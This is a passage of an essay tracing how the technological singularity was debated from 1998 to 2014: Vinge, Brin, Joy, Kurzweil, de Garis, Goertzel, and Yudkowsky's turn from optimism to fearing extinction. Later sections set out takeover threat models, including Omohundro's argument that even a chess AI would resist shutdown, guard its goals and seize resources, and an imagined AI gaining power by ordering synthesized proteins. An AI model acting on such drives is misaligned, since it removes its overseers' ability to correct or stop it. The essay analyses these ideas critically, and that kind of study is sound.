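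Hanson's selection from the mailing list, with posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), opens with the programmer Hal Finney arguing that people might be able to predict the aspects of posthuman behavior that affect them most. He pointed out that butterflies understand nothing of human society but still avoid large animals, including us. However, butterflies acquired this ability through natural selection, which took many generations and killed many butterflies, while humanity might get only one encounter with posthumans.

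Vinge still leaned toward the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. But he increasingly found a milder view plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a human one and relies on extraordinarily good intuition.

### Brin's three futures

The physicist and novelist David Brin saw only three possible futures for humanity. It might achieve some form of singularity, or at least become a higher and more knowledgeable society, which could have problems of its own. It might destroy itself. Or it might retreat to a more traditional way of life that discourages the kind of exploration that leads to the other two outcomes. Brin later expanded the list to four.

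Brin thought a singularity highly likely, and wrote that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to more nations, groups and individuals, so people would need to become much saner and wiser very quickly to survive. That is a reason to want a singularity, but it doesn't make one more likely. Brin also offered some evidence for expecting one, since he believed that education and good sense in Western countries had never been higher.

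Vinge identified his own Singularity with the first future on Brin's list. Brin had listed self-destruction as an alternative to that future, but Vinge added that, unfortunately, the Singularity did not rule out "side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

Vinge considered self-destruction by weapons a separate and quite plausible danger. He feared that the peaceful 1990s were only a short pause before such weapons became widely available. He added that if intelligent species usually kill themselves, this would explain better than the Singularity why we see no alien civilizations. By his account, humanity can destroy itself with weapons before it reaches the Singularity, or reach the Singularity and die as a result. Case 5, in which people use AI to design a virus, falls under the first possibility, and the squiggle maximizer in case 2 falls under the second.

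In another reply, Vinge imagined two states with secret military programs, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". The deaths would be part of a Singularity if the superintelligence caused them, but not if they came from a panicked nuclear strike just before it arrived.

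Vinge attached a more hopeful scenario to his replies, in a short essay from 1996. He observed that people fear the posthuman era because they think of how humans treat animals, a comparison he had used himself in 1993. He now suggested that bacteria might be a better model. They compete, but they also exchange genes across a wide range of types, so the losers contribute to later solutions. Similarly, when a company fails, its knowledge often survives and few of its people die. If superhuman minds shared knowledge and merged as freely, the result "need not be one of cold extinction". The analogy depends on the losers having something that the winners want, and a superintelligence might copy everything useful that people know and have no further need of them.

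On the mailing list, Vinge wrote that the posthuman environment was "not at all specified or restricted" by his concept. In his posts in the selection by Finney and colleagues, an exasperated Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his views on how fast those changes would come. A concept that leaves out the speed of change gives a critic of rapid growth little to attack. But the vagueness is an advantage for the question of survival, as it is in any outcome-neutral definition.

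### Yudkowsky's moral machines

Yudkowsky, still a teenager, answered the demand for a definition differently. In a post in the thread *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he wrote that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it. He wanted to discuss "Earth's Singularity", not a concept in Vinge's mind. On this view, the Singularity is an event in the world, and people find out what it does to humans by investigating it. They still need a description to identify the event, and Yudkowsky's was runaway positive feedback, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

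That description is neutral. His commentary for Hanson likewise begins with a warning that he did not know whether the Singularity would improve humans or take them apart for spare atoms. He said he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose between it and humanity. But when he asked whether the Singularity was a good thing, he answered "Yes".

His reasoning rests on a claim about intelligence and morality that he held, in one form or another, from about 1996 to 2000. It comes to this:

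1. Moral questions have true answers.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will find those answers.
3. A mind that finds them will act on them.

It follows that a sufficiently intelligent machine will do what is right. Yudkowsky himself made the weaker claim that superintelligences would be better able to work out the ultimate good and bring it about, and more likely to be influenced by it. But he also claimed that if the Singularity were evil, the new minds would reform, leave or shut themselves down. They would already have thought of any sound objection that a human could raise. He wrote that if they exterminated you, their reasons would be so compelling that you would agree to die if you were as intelligent as they were.

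If Yudkowsky was right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would kill everyone only if doing so were morally right, and by his standard that outcome would be good. A machine that wrongly killed everyone would not be intelligent enough, so a superintelligence that wrongly kills humanity is close to impossible. "The singularity happened" and "the outcome was good" still mean different things, but they are true in the same cases, so someone who accepts the argument has little reason to distinguish them.

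Yudkowsky wrote that most intelligent species reach a Singularity, and that the only way to avoid one is to die out first. He listed nuclear war, runaway nanotechnology and "imposing arbitrary coercions on AIs" among the ways to die out. On this view, a species that wiped itself out by trying to control its machines would have failed to reach the Singularity. Tom could cite this in support of his claim that we will die before we get there.

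The argument makes a good outcome part of what "singularity" means, but not human survival. Humanity could still go extinct, as long as its extinction was justified. Like Moravec, Yudkowsky thought the end of biological humanity might be acceptable. Moravec thought so because he saw the machines as our children, and Yudkowsky because he expected them to know better than we do.

Bostrom's park bench example, from a commentary in the same collection, contradicts the third premise. Bostrom thought that a machine could have any level of intelligence and still care only about benches. It might understand human morality perfectly well, as an atheist can understand the rules of a religion, without that knowledge affecting its goals. The second premise doesn't help Yudkowsky, because a machine could find the right answer without caring about it. Yudkowsky could reply that a mind without arbitrary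 goals would have nothing to follow except moral truth. But then his conclusion would apply only to machines designed that way, not to superintelligence in general.

Yudkowsky recommended that the machine begin with no fixed goal beyond finding out what was worth doing. If its reasoning went wrong, that goal would collapse and the machine would become inert. He thought it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, because a machine told to serve humans might come to take "humans" to mean robots, or "serve" to mean exterminate. In 1959, Good had instead advised giving machines the aim of serving people.

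But a machine still looking for the right answer might try to get a lot of computing power for the search, and this could kill people before the machine had worked out whether killing them was wrong. Yudkowsky himself expected the Earth and the Sun to be "reshaped into computing elements".

Yudkowsky acknowledged that the first premise might be false. He wrote that if morality is only a product of evolution and differs between observers, he could be "suicidally wrong", though immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. Vinge felt a strong emotional pull toward Yudkowsky's commentary, which made him distrust it. He noted that it presented the Singularity as both good and practically inevitable. He said many of the most successful ideologies had made both claims regardless of whether they were true, though he added that they sometimes are.

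In 1991, an Extropian writing as Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. The word later came to mean an activist or "friend" of the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky described Singularitarians as people who think that the Singularity is possible, that it would benefit the world, and that they should work to bring it about. Someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone could have been a Singularitarian under the 1991 definition, but not under Yudkowsky's. He later gave up the moral argument behind his confidence and came to fear that outcome himself.

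## 2000 to 2005: Joy's warning, Kurzweil's optimism and Brin's "negative singularity"

Few people outside transhumanist circles had followed these arguments before April 2000, when *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that the technologies he had spent his career advancing might lead to human extinction. Kurzweil became his best-known opponent, though the two disagreed less about the danger than about how to respond to it. Brin then gave the good and bad outcomes separate names, "positive singularity" and "negative singularity".

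### Joy's warning

Joy dated his worries to 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In it, Joy read that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide. He found the passage convincing, then discovered that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with homemade bombs. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but didn't think this refuted the argument.

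Moravec's *Robot* worried Joy further. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. But people can also get used to a process that is killing them off, as in case 3.

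Joy singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a virus or a tiny robot that reproduces could spread around the world from a single release. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organization, while Joy thought the newer technologies would take little more than knowledge. *The Potential Dangers of Technological Advance*, an essay that draws on his, repeats his point that ideas need no mining or refining and that people can copy them freely. A small group, or even one person, might therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that only governments had managed before.

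He described several ways people might die out. Somebody might release an engineered plague, deliberately or by mistake. Self-copying machines too small to see might turn the living world into more of themselves, which nanotechnologists call the "gray goo" problem. Or intelligent robots, which Joy thought possible by about 2030, might reproduce and displace us. Only the robots would need to be intelligent. Gray goo could be less intelligent than a bacterium, so it could kill everyone without a singularity in Vinge's sense.

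Joy didn't find uploading comforting either. He thought a robot's existence would probably be nothing like a human one, and that the robots would in no sense be our children, which is what Moravec had called them.

Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who thought that we had "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil's optimistic estimate still allows for a nearly one in two chance of failure.

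Joy proposed "relinquishment", asking people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He wanted governments to verify that laboratories complied, and scientists to take something like a doctor's oath not to work on weapons of mass destruction. He admitted that verification would be difficult because so much of the research was commercial. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by an international ban. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program.

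### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought the dangerous technologies were too far off to worry about. In *The law of accelerating returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that most forecasters assume progress will continue at today's rate, when the rate itself is rising. He recalled a Nobel laureate who had said self-copying nanotechnology was 100 years away. Kurzweil answered that 100 years of progress at today's rate would take only 25 years.

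He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice today's rate, the second at four times and the third at eight times, then the first 25 years bring

10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100 years' worth of progress.

Ten such decades bring 20,460 years' worth of progress, which matches his claim that the 21st century would see about 20,000. If the rate instead rises smoothly from today's level, the same 100 years' worth takes about 30 years and the whole century brings about 14,800. The Nobel laureate would be wrong on either calculation, provided the doubling continues and it makes sense to measure progress this way.

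Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also estimated how quickly gray goo could destroy the living world. He put the number of carbon atoms in all living things at about 10⁴⁵ and the number in one self-copying robot at about 10⁶, so about 10³⁹ robots would use up all that carbon. Starting from one robot, the population would reach that size after about 130 doublings, since 2¹³⁰ is about 10³⁹. At 100 seconds per doubling, this would take about three and a half hours.

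He thought that the goo would in practice need weeks to spread around the globe, because the robots would have to travel. But an attacker could first let them spread thinly, using only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵, so that nobody noticed. If the robots then started copying themselves everywhere at once, 50 more doublings would use up the rest of the carbon in about an hour and a half.

Kurzweil still thought that relinquishment would fail. A biologist designing a drug needs much the same knowledge as a terrorist designing a virus, so a ban broad enough to stop the terrorist would also stop the biologist. Only a totalitarian government could enforce it. Some people would carry on in secret, and responsible scientists would stop developing defenses against them. He did accept narrower bans, for example on building robots that can copy themselves in the wild. In the Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology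 (2006), he again argued that technology brings serious perils and that we can't simply relinquish it.

He proposed instead to develop defenses faster than weapons. He gave the example of computer viruses, which also copy themselves. Programmers have never eliminated them, but antivirus software has kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computers. He wanted similar defenses against engineered diseases and, eventually, against gray goo, which tiny robots would fight like an immune system.

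Joy had already objected that such an immune system might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as the body's does in autoimmune disease. Kurzweil replied that nobody would choose to live without an immune system to avoid autoimmune disease. This is a fair answer if failures are local. One person's immune system can fail without killing anyone else, but there might be only one immune system for the whole planet.

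The comparison with software has a similar weakness. Programmers learn from each computer virus because the harm is survivable, but a defense against something that could kill everyone has to work the first time. Kurzweil thought this difference partly supported his argument, since people would take a deadly threat more seriously. He also complained that regulators slow new medicines, while a terrorist can release a biological virus without anyone's approval.

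By the end of 2005, Kurzweil and Joy had found a case where both favored relinquishment. After scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, the two men wrote a joint article in the *New York Times* that called the publication extremely foolish and asked for a crash program to develop defenses against new viruses. *The End of the World*, an essay by a computer scientist who lists Joy's article as reading, takes a position close to Kurzweil's. It treats the threat as real but is optimistic that solutions and countervailing forces exist.

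### "Neither utopian nor dystopian"

In the book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". He calls this period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and predicts that it will change the ideas that give our lives meaning, including our ideas about death.

People who quote the definition often leave that phrase out. Wood's version for Transpolitica replaces it with an ellipsis. Kurzweil (2006) is just as careless in *Reinventing humanity*, where he gives almost the same definition without the phrase and then immediately predicts that we will combine our brain power with that of our machines.

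The phrase shows that Kurzweil did not define the Singularity as a paradise, but not that his definition covers human extinction. Extinction would be deep and irreversible, but "human life will be transformed" is an odd way to describe it, and people must be alive for their ideas about the meaning of their lives to change. The subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, also implies that humans will survive. Elsewhere in the book, he describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and technology, in a world that is "still human" but has gone beyond its biological roots.

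So Kurzweil's definition leaves open how good the future will be, but it seems to assume that humans survive, at least as posthumans. If the squiggle maximizer of case 2 killed everyone in 2044, change would have been fast enough for his definition, but nobody would have merged with machines. The definition is unclear about such a case, so Kurzweil could say either that the Singularity had failed to arrive or that it had gone wrong.

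He dated the Singularity to 2045, the year in which he expected new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all the human brains of 2005. He estimated that matching one human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so matching ten billion takes 10²⁶. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computers, it would then add 10³⁵ calculations per second every year.

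That calculation would hold even if no people were alive in 2045, as long as something kept building computers. Kurzweil's confidence that we will be alive to benefit must come from his claim about merging with machines.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expected robots the size of blood cells to enter the brain through its blood vessels and link its neurons to computers. People would think partly with their own neurons and partly with machines, and the machine part would grow until it did nearly all the thinking. He thought the person would survive this, because the atoms in our bodies are already constantly being replaced. He compared himself to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream.

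If Kurzweil is right, there need be no robot revolt, because the superintelligent beings will be us. This is a much better reason for hope than Yudkowsky's in the 1990s, which relied on the claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind is moral. Kurzweil needed to claim only that these minds would start out human and keep human values as they grew.

Kurzweil was less reassuring about hostile AI than his reputation suggests. He wrote that there would be no absolute protection against "strong AI", his term for machines with at least human intelligence. He thought the best policy was an open market in which companies improved AI in small steps and customers could reject any step they disliked. He expected strong AI to come from many sources and eventually to be inside our bodies and brains, and wrote that it would reflect our values "because it will be us".

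The computer scientist Bill Hibbard's generally favorable *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) complained that Kurzweil described the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with defenses against them, but did not do the same for AI. Kurzweil's market could reject a product that noticeably harmed its users, but it would not reject a machine that behaved well until nobody could switch it off.

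The merger would also have to come early enough. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with it couldn't tell it from a person, and that the brain robots would arrive at about the same time. But the two depend on different kinds of research. A company can copy a new AI program onto thousands of computers in a day. Putting millions of robots into a living brain would require years of medical trials, and Kurzweil complained about how long regulators take. If the AI came first, it would remain separate from humans until the robots arrived, and he expected machines to surpass human intelligence soon after matching it.

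A delay matters more when machines improve quickly. If their power doubled every year, machines that equaled a human brain today would be 32 times as powerful as the brain after five years and 1,024 times as powerful after ten. Transpolitica lists as an open question whether people can upgrade themselves fast enough to keep up with purely artificial minds.

Even a merger that came in time might not keep people in charge. Kurzweil thought that the biological part of our intelligence was essentially fixed while the nonbiological part grew exponentially. If the two parts were equal at first and the machine part doubled every year, the neurons would supply less than a thousandth of the mind's power after ten years and less than a millionth after twenty. The person's values would then survive only if the machine part shared them. Engineers face the same problem of instilling values in a separate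 machine, though this might be easier in a merged mind if the machine part had learned from the neurons all along.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford predicted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Next Big Thing?* that some people would refuse to merge with machines for religious or aesthetic reasons, and thought Kurzweil seemed unaware of how many might not share his goals. In 1998, Benford had similarly said that most of humanity would not take part in Vinge's Singularity, and that those who did would have to defend themselves against the envy of the rest.

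Others might want to merge but be unable to afford it. Kurzweil replied to such worries that new technologies start out expensive and bad, then become cheap and good. In 2005 he said this took about ten years and expected that to shrink to two or three. But if the technology doubles in power every year, even a three-year delay leaves the poor with an eighth of what the rich have. That might be as harmless as owning an old phone. Or it might leave the poor at the mercy of minds eight times as powerful as theirs, in which case Kurzweil's merger would protect them only if the people who merged first were kind.

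### Brin's four futures

Brin agreed with Joy that technology was putting terrible weapons within the reach of individuals, and with Kurzweil that banning research was a bad answer. Transpolitica dates his essay *Singularities and Nightmares* to 2004. It later appeared in a collection on nanotechnology that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced in *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006). Brin described four possible futures, one more than he had given Vinge in 1998:

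- **Self-destruction:** people ruin themselves through war, ecological collapse or some other disaster.
- **Positive singularity:** society becomes much more knowledgeable, and ordinary people can choose to improve themselves dramatically.
- **Negative singularity:** technology advances just as spectacularly, but in ways that people of our generation would find unpalatable.
- **Retreat:** people return to a more traditional society that suppresses dangerous technology. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post introducing Brin to its readers, calls this neo-Luddism.

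The new item is the negative singularity, which makes room for Vinge's reply to the earlier list, that a singularity might itself destroy humanity.

Brin calls the negative singularity "a version of self-destruction", so the categories overlap. His examples of a negative singularity include *The Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and *The Matrix*, in which they keep people as a source of power. For Brin, then, superintelligent machines that killed everyone would be both a negative singularity and a form of self-destruction. A nuclear war or the engineered virus of case 5 would only be self-destruction, since neither requires a leap in technology beyond the weapon itself.

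Brin's "negative singularity" also includes a future in which nobody is killed, but superhuman beings pat us on the head and go off to do things we will never understand. He remarks that critics such as Joy find even this version loathsome. Because the term covers nearly everything from the murder of all humans to a loss of status, predicting a negative singularity does not necessarily mean predicting human extinction.

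Brin judges a singularity by the taste of people alive now. Most of them would find Moravec's future, in which biological humans fade away and machines inherit the world, unpalatable. Moravec did not, and he could have accepted every fact in Brin's description of a negative singularity and still called it positive. Brin's adjectives therefore express value judgments, and people with different values will apply them differently. Because the noun is neutral, Ruth, who says that the singularity will kill us, could call what she expects a negative singularity, and Tom could understand her without giving up his hope for a positive one.

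Brin also requires a positive singularity to be voluntary and to leave people's core values more or less intact. A government that forced everyone to merge with machines would fail this test even if the results were good. Kurzweil's merger could pass if the people who refused it were still safe.

In 1998 Brin had called a singularity highly likely. In the essay he argued that neither optimists nor pessimists could prove that one of the four paths was more likely than the others, because our models can't predict a much more complex future society. He is right that there is no proof, but people often judge one outcome more likely than another without proof, and his own worry about cheap weapons is a reason to take self-destruction seriously.

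In *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity*, Brin (2009) recommended the essay again. His host quoted an email in which Brin complained that his singularity friends thought him "an awful grouch" and his conservative friends thought him "a godmaker freak". In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) still distances himself from the pessimists, using "glowering doomers" to describe people who predict that cold, unsympathetic machine minds will crush humanity.

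Wood adopted Brin's distinction to criticize people who assume the Singularity will go well. He thinks their overconfidence makes it harder for the public to take the subject seriously. In Transpolitica's chapter, he compares AI to a child whose choices astonish its parents. He hopes AI's makers can bias it toward human well-being by building in a "prime directive" to be good to people, but admits this will be hard because philosophers, poets and engineers would all define being good to people differently.

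Wood (2025) still uses the terms in *An audacious singularity analogy*, where he contrasts the "sustainable superabundance" he hopes for with a "negative technological singularity", which he also calls Catastrophic General Intelligence. He argues that people have to publicize the dangers if they want the good outcome, though he doesn't think publicity will be enough.

### De Garis's war over the machines

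Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who had spent years trying to build artificial brains, thought the argument between people like Joy and people like Kurzweil would end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he called godlike machines "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He expected them to become possible this century and to be trillions of times more intelligent than people.

He predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build them. "Cosmists" would want to, even at the risk of extinction, because they would see creating such minds as the most important thing people could ever do. "Terrans" would refuse to accept that risk, because nobody could be sure how an artilect would treat humans.

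De Garis thought the Terrans would attack first. It would be too late to stop the artilects once they existed, so Terrans who believed everyone's life was at stake would feel justified in killing the Cosmists while they still could. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He noted that the death tolls of major wars had risen steeply since the early 19th century as weapons improved, and extrapolated to a war that would kill billions, which he called "gigadeath". De Garis leaned toward the Cosmists himself, although the prospect horrified him.

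Kurzweil thought that merging with machines would leave no separate party to fight, but on de Garis's account it would not prevent this war. De Garis imagined a mother who adds a speck of advanced computing material to her baby's brain. The speck would have vastly more computing power than the brain, so a Terran would say that she had killed her child and replaced it with an artilect that looked human. Terrans would therefore see people who merged with machines as more of the enemy.

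De Garis's death toll is little more than a guess, since a few past wars can't show how many people a future one will kill. His forecast also assumes that people will see the artilects coming in time to fight over them. If Hillis was right that the changes will be gradual and people will get used to them, people may never think a war is worth fighting. But de Garis did take seriously the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from accounts of gradual disempowerment.

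Most of the deaths that de Garis predicted would occur before any artilect existed, as people killed each other over a singularity that had not happened. Jedlička's term "social singularity" fits this better than "singularity", because the upheaval would come from people's expectations about machines. A technological singularity might never happen if the Terrans won, but if the Cosmists won and built their artilects, the survivors might still face the danger that the Terrans had feared.

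## 2000 to 2014: The Singularity Institute comes to fear extinction and drops the word

Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 because he wanted superintelligence to exist as soon as possible. By the end of 2002 he had concluded that the machine he once planned to build would have killed everyone. The institute kept "Singularity" in its name for another ten years while it warned of that danger. It dropped the word in 2013 for stated reasons that had little to do with extinction.

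### The argument that Yudkowsky gave up

Yudkowsky had believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom objected in a mailing-list exchange in December 1998 that some very intelligent people are wicked. He wanted the builders of a superintelligence to give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that if the builders defined "human" too rigidly, the machine might keep people alive forever and forbid them to change, even to relieve their boredom. He saw a 1% chance that such constraints could produce paradise where the alternative was extermination. He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

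Yudkowsky was right that a badly specified goal could be disastrous, and he kept this worry when he changed his mind about the rest.

His confidence also depended on an argument about expected value. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of autobiographical posts he wrote in 2008 and later collected on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded. Suppose there is a probability p that life has a meaning, which a superintelligence could find and act on, and that this would be worth V. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome has a value of zero. The expected value of building the machine is then

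p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V,

which is positive however small p is. Anyone who objected that the machine would kill everyone had to mean either that killing everyone was right or that nothing was right. In the second case, there was nothing wrong with building it.

The mistake is assigning a value of zero to the case where life has no meaning, because people can want to live even if no argument for their survival would persuade every possible mind. If the machine kills everyone in that case, and their deaths are a loss of L, the expected value becomes p × V − (1 − p) × L. If p is 10%, building the machine is worthwhile only if V is more than nine times L. Yudkowsky himself concluded that he had unknowingly confused an argument that would compel any mind to act with what people mean when they call something "right".

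### How he changed his mind

The first doubt came in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when it occurred to Yudkowsky that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. He thought Brian Atkins, who had founded the institute with him and Sabine Atkins and was funding it, would probably want to live either way. People like Atkins would have a reason to oppose the project, and Yudkowsky hated the idea of a fight over the Singularity. So he began to work out how programmers could give a machine a fallback morality, in case it didn't find one by itself.

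By 2001 Yudkowsky had named the fallback "Friendly AI", but he still thought of it as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls dropping a 1999 scheme for an open-source "Manhattan Project" to build AI. Otherwise he changed little. He still wanted to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money, and he kept repeating the usual arguments against relinquishment, the policy Joy had proposed.

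Yudkowsky lost the rest of his confidence while trying to write a science fiction story. *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes the plot device, a physical effect that forces a particular outcome to occur. He decided that the effect, minds and evolution were all "optimization processes", which squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. A process can do this without wanting anything, so there is no reason to expect it to consider whether its goal is worthy.

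He then realized that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. He thought that, to the extent the design was coherent, it would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. In the 1990s he had expected such a machine to become inert if it failed to find a goal.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates this realization to late 2002. He had already accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but had thought the Singularity was "invulnerable" because, if people survived to reach it, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his intentions and arguments were. He decided to admit that he didn't know how to build such a machine safely and to stop planning to write code.

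Nearly all of this history comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote it about six years after the event. He admitted that he could hardly bear to reread his old writing and wasn't sure in what order things had happened. One commenter remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. The 1998 exchange with Bostrom at least confirms the starting point and shows that Yudkowsky had heard the main objection to his view four years before he accepted it.

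### Why a superintelligence might kill people by default

Yudkowsky set out what he now believed in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro supplied an important part of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, published the same year. It has four steps:

1. A mind can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
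2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and by a machine that stays switched on.
3. A superintelligence could take the resources and stop people from switching it off.
4. Unless its goals protect people, it will therefore use the matter and energy they need, and they will die.

"By default" means that people die unless the builders succeed in giving the machine goals that protect them, so the argument is compatible with some superintelligences being safe.

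The first step is Bostrom's point about park benches, and a formula makes it clearer. An optimizer of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind chooses the action a with the highest expected value,

Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability that the action leads to outcome o, U(o) is how highly the machine ranks that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. A more intelligent machine has more accurate probabilities and considers more actions. Neither improvement changes U, which could count happy people or molecular squiggles.

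A commenter named Roko objected that some minds, including his own, don't work like this, and that he had seen no evidence that minds become optimizers when they modify themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximize expected utility. The objection limits how far the formula applies, but it does not affect the first step, which requires only that a mind can be very intelligent without caring about people. Clever, wicked humans already suggest that this is possible.

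Omohundro supplied the second step by arguing that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers and acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. Suppose that such a robot expects to win 1,000 games if it keeps running, but has a 20% chance of being switched off before it wins any. It can then expect 800 wins. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up 50 wins, it can expect 950. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't pursue its goal when it is off.

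Omohundro also thought that such a machine would protect its goals from change. A robot that stopped caring about chess would win fewer games, so a robot that wants to win at chess has a reason to prevent that change. If he is right, people can't count on a dangerous machine to grow kinder as it becomes more intelligent. But he described these drives as tendencies that would be present unless someone counteracted them. For example, a robot that wanted above all to obey its operators would let them switch it off.

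The third step is about power. In his chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays somebody to mix the results or tricks them into it. The mixture builds simple molecular machines, which build better ones. Hanson doubted that a single project could get so far ahead of everyone else. In their 2008 debate, later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors that its tools will soon let it dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. He thought self-improving AI was on that scale, so they still disagreed about whether self-improving AI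 was a special case.

The last step explains why a machine need not hate people to kill them. In Yudkowsky's best-known sentence on the subject, the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This is case 2, the squiggle maximizer. A machine that cares only about squiggles has no reason to spare people, even though the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A machine that cared about people even slightly might leave them alone, because it would give up so little by doing so.

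The argument is strongest as a warning that intelligence alone won't protect us. To show that people will probably die, it also needs the claim that builders who try to create a kind machine will probably fail. In his chapter, Yudkowsky illustrated how they might fail with a proposal by Hibbard, the computer scientist who reviewed Kurzweil's book. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to value it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

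Hibbard objected that a machine that powerful could easily tell a person from a picture. It surely could, but that ability would not change its goal. If its training had given it a goal that pictures satisfied, it would still make pictures. The example does not show that better training would fail to give it the right goal, so Hibbard could still hope for that.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

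The institute had helped to fund OpenCog, Goertzel's project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think about any subject as a person can. He had held the title of director of research at the institute and was still an adviser. After he wrote about his work in 2010, people influenced by the institute filled his blog with comments hoping that he would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

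Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied that he accepted part of what they feared. He agreed that AGI might "wipe out humanity entirely" in the worst case. What he rejected was the claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without first proving it safe would be highly likely to end the human race. He complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises:

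1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from a machine without provably safe goals will very likely produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

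Goertzel thought the first premise plausible but wasn't convinced. He thought greater intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings, but he was no surer of this than of the opposite. The premise also matters less than it seems to, because engineers copy what they know and test what they build rather than picking minds at random. Yudkowsky replied that the target is so small that hoping to hit it without understanding it is like hoping to win the lottery. That is a good answer to people who aren't trying to hit the target, but Goertzel intended to try.

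He disagreed more firmly with the second premise. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have already changed a great deal and take many forms. But values that survive many changes made by people can still be easy to lose when programmers try to copy them into a machine. Goertzel himself called them "nebulous and fuzzy", and he thought a machine would learn them best by living among people.

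Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible, but only after a machine had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014), the novelist Ramez Naam raised another reason for doubt, pointing out that many interesting computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. For example, a computer that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices needs 2ⁿ steps, so a thousand times as much computing power lets it handle only about ten more choices. The journalist George Dvorsky replied that a machine might not need enormous processing power to do great damage. Dvorsky had a point, since a good but imperfect solution often works very well. Naam's argument makes runaway improvement less likely, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous machine.

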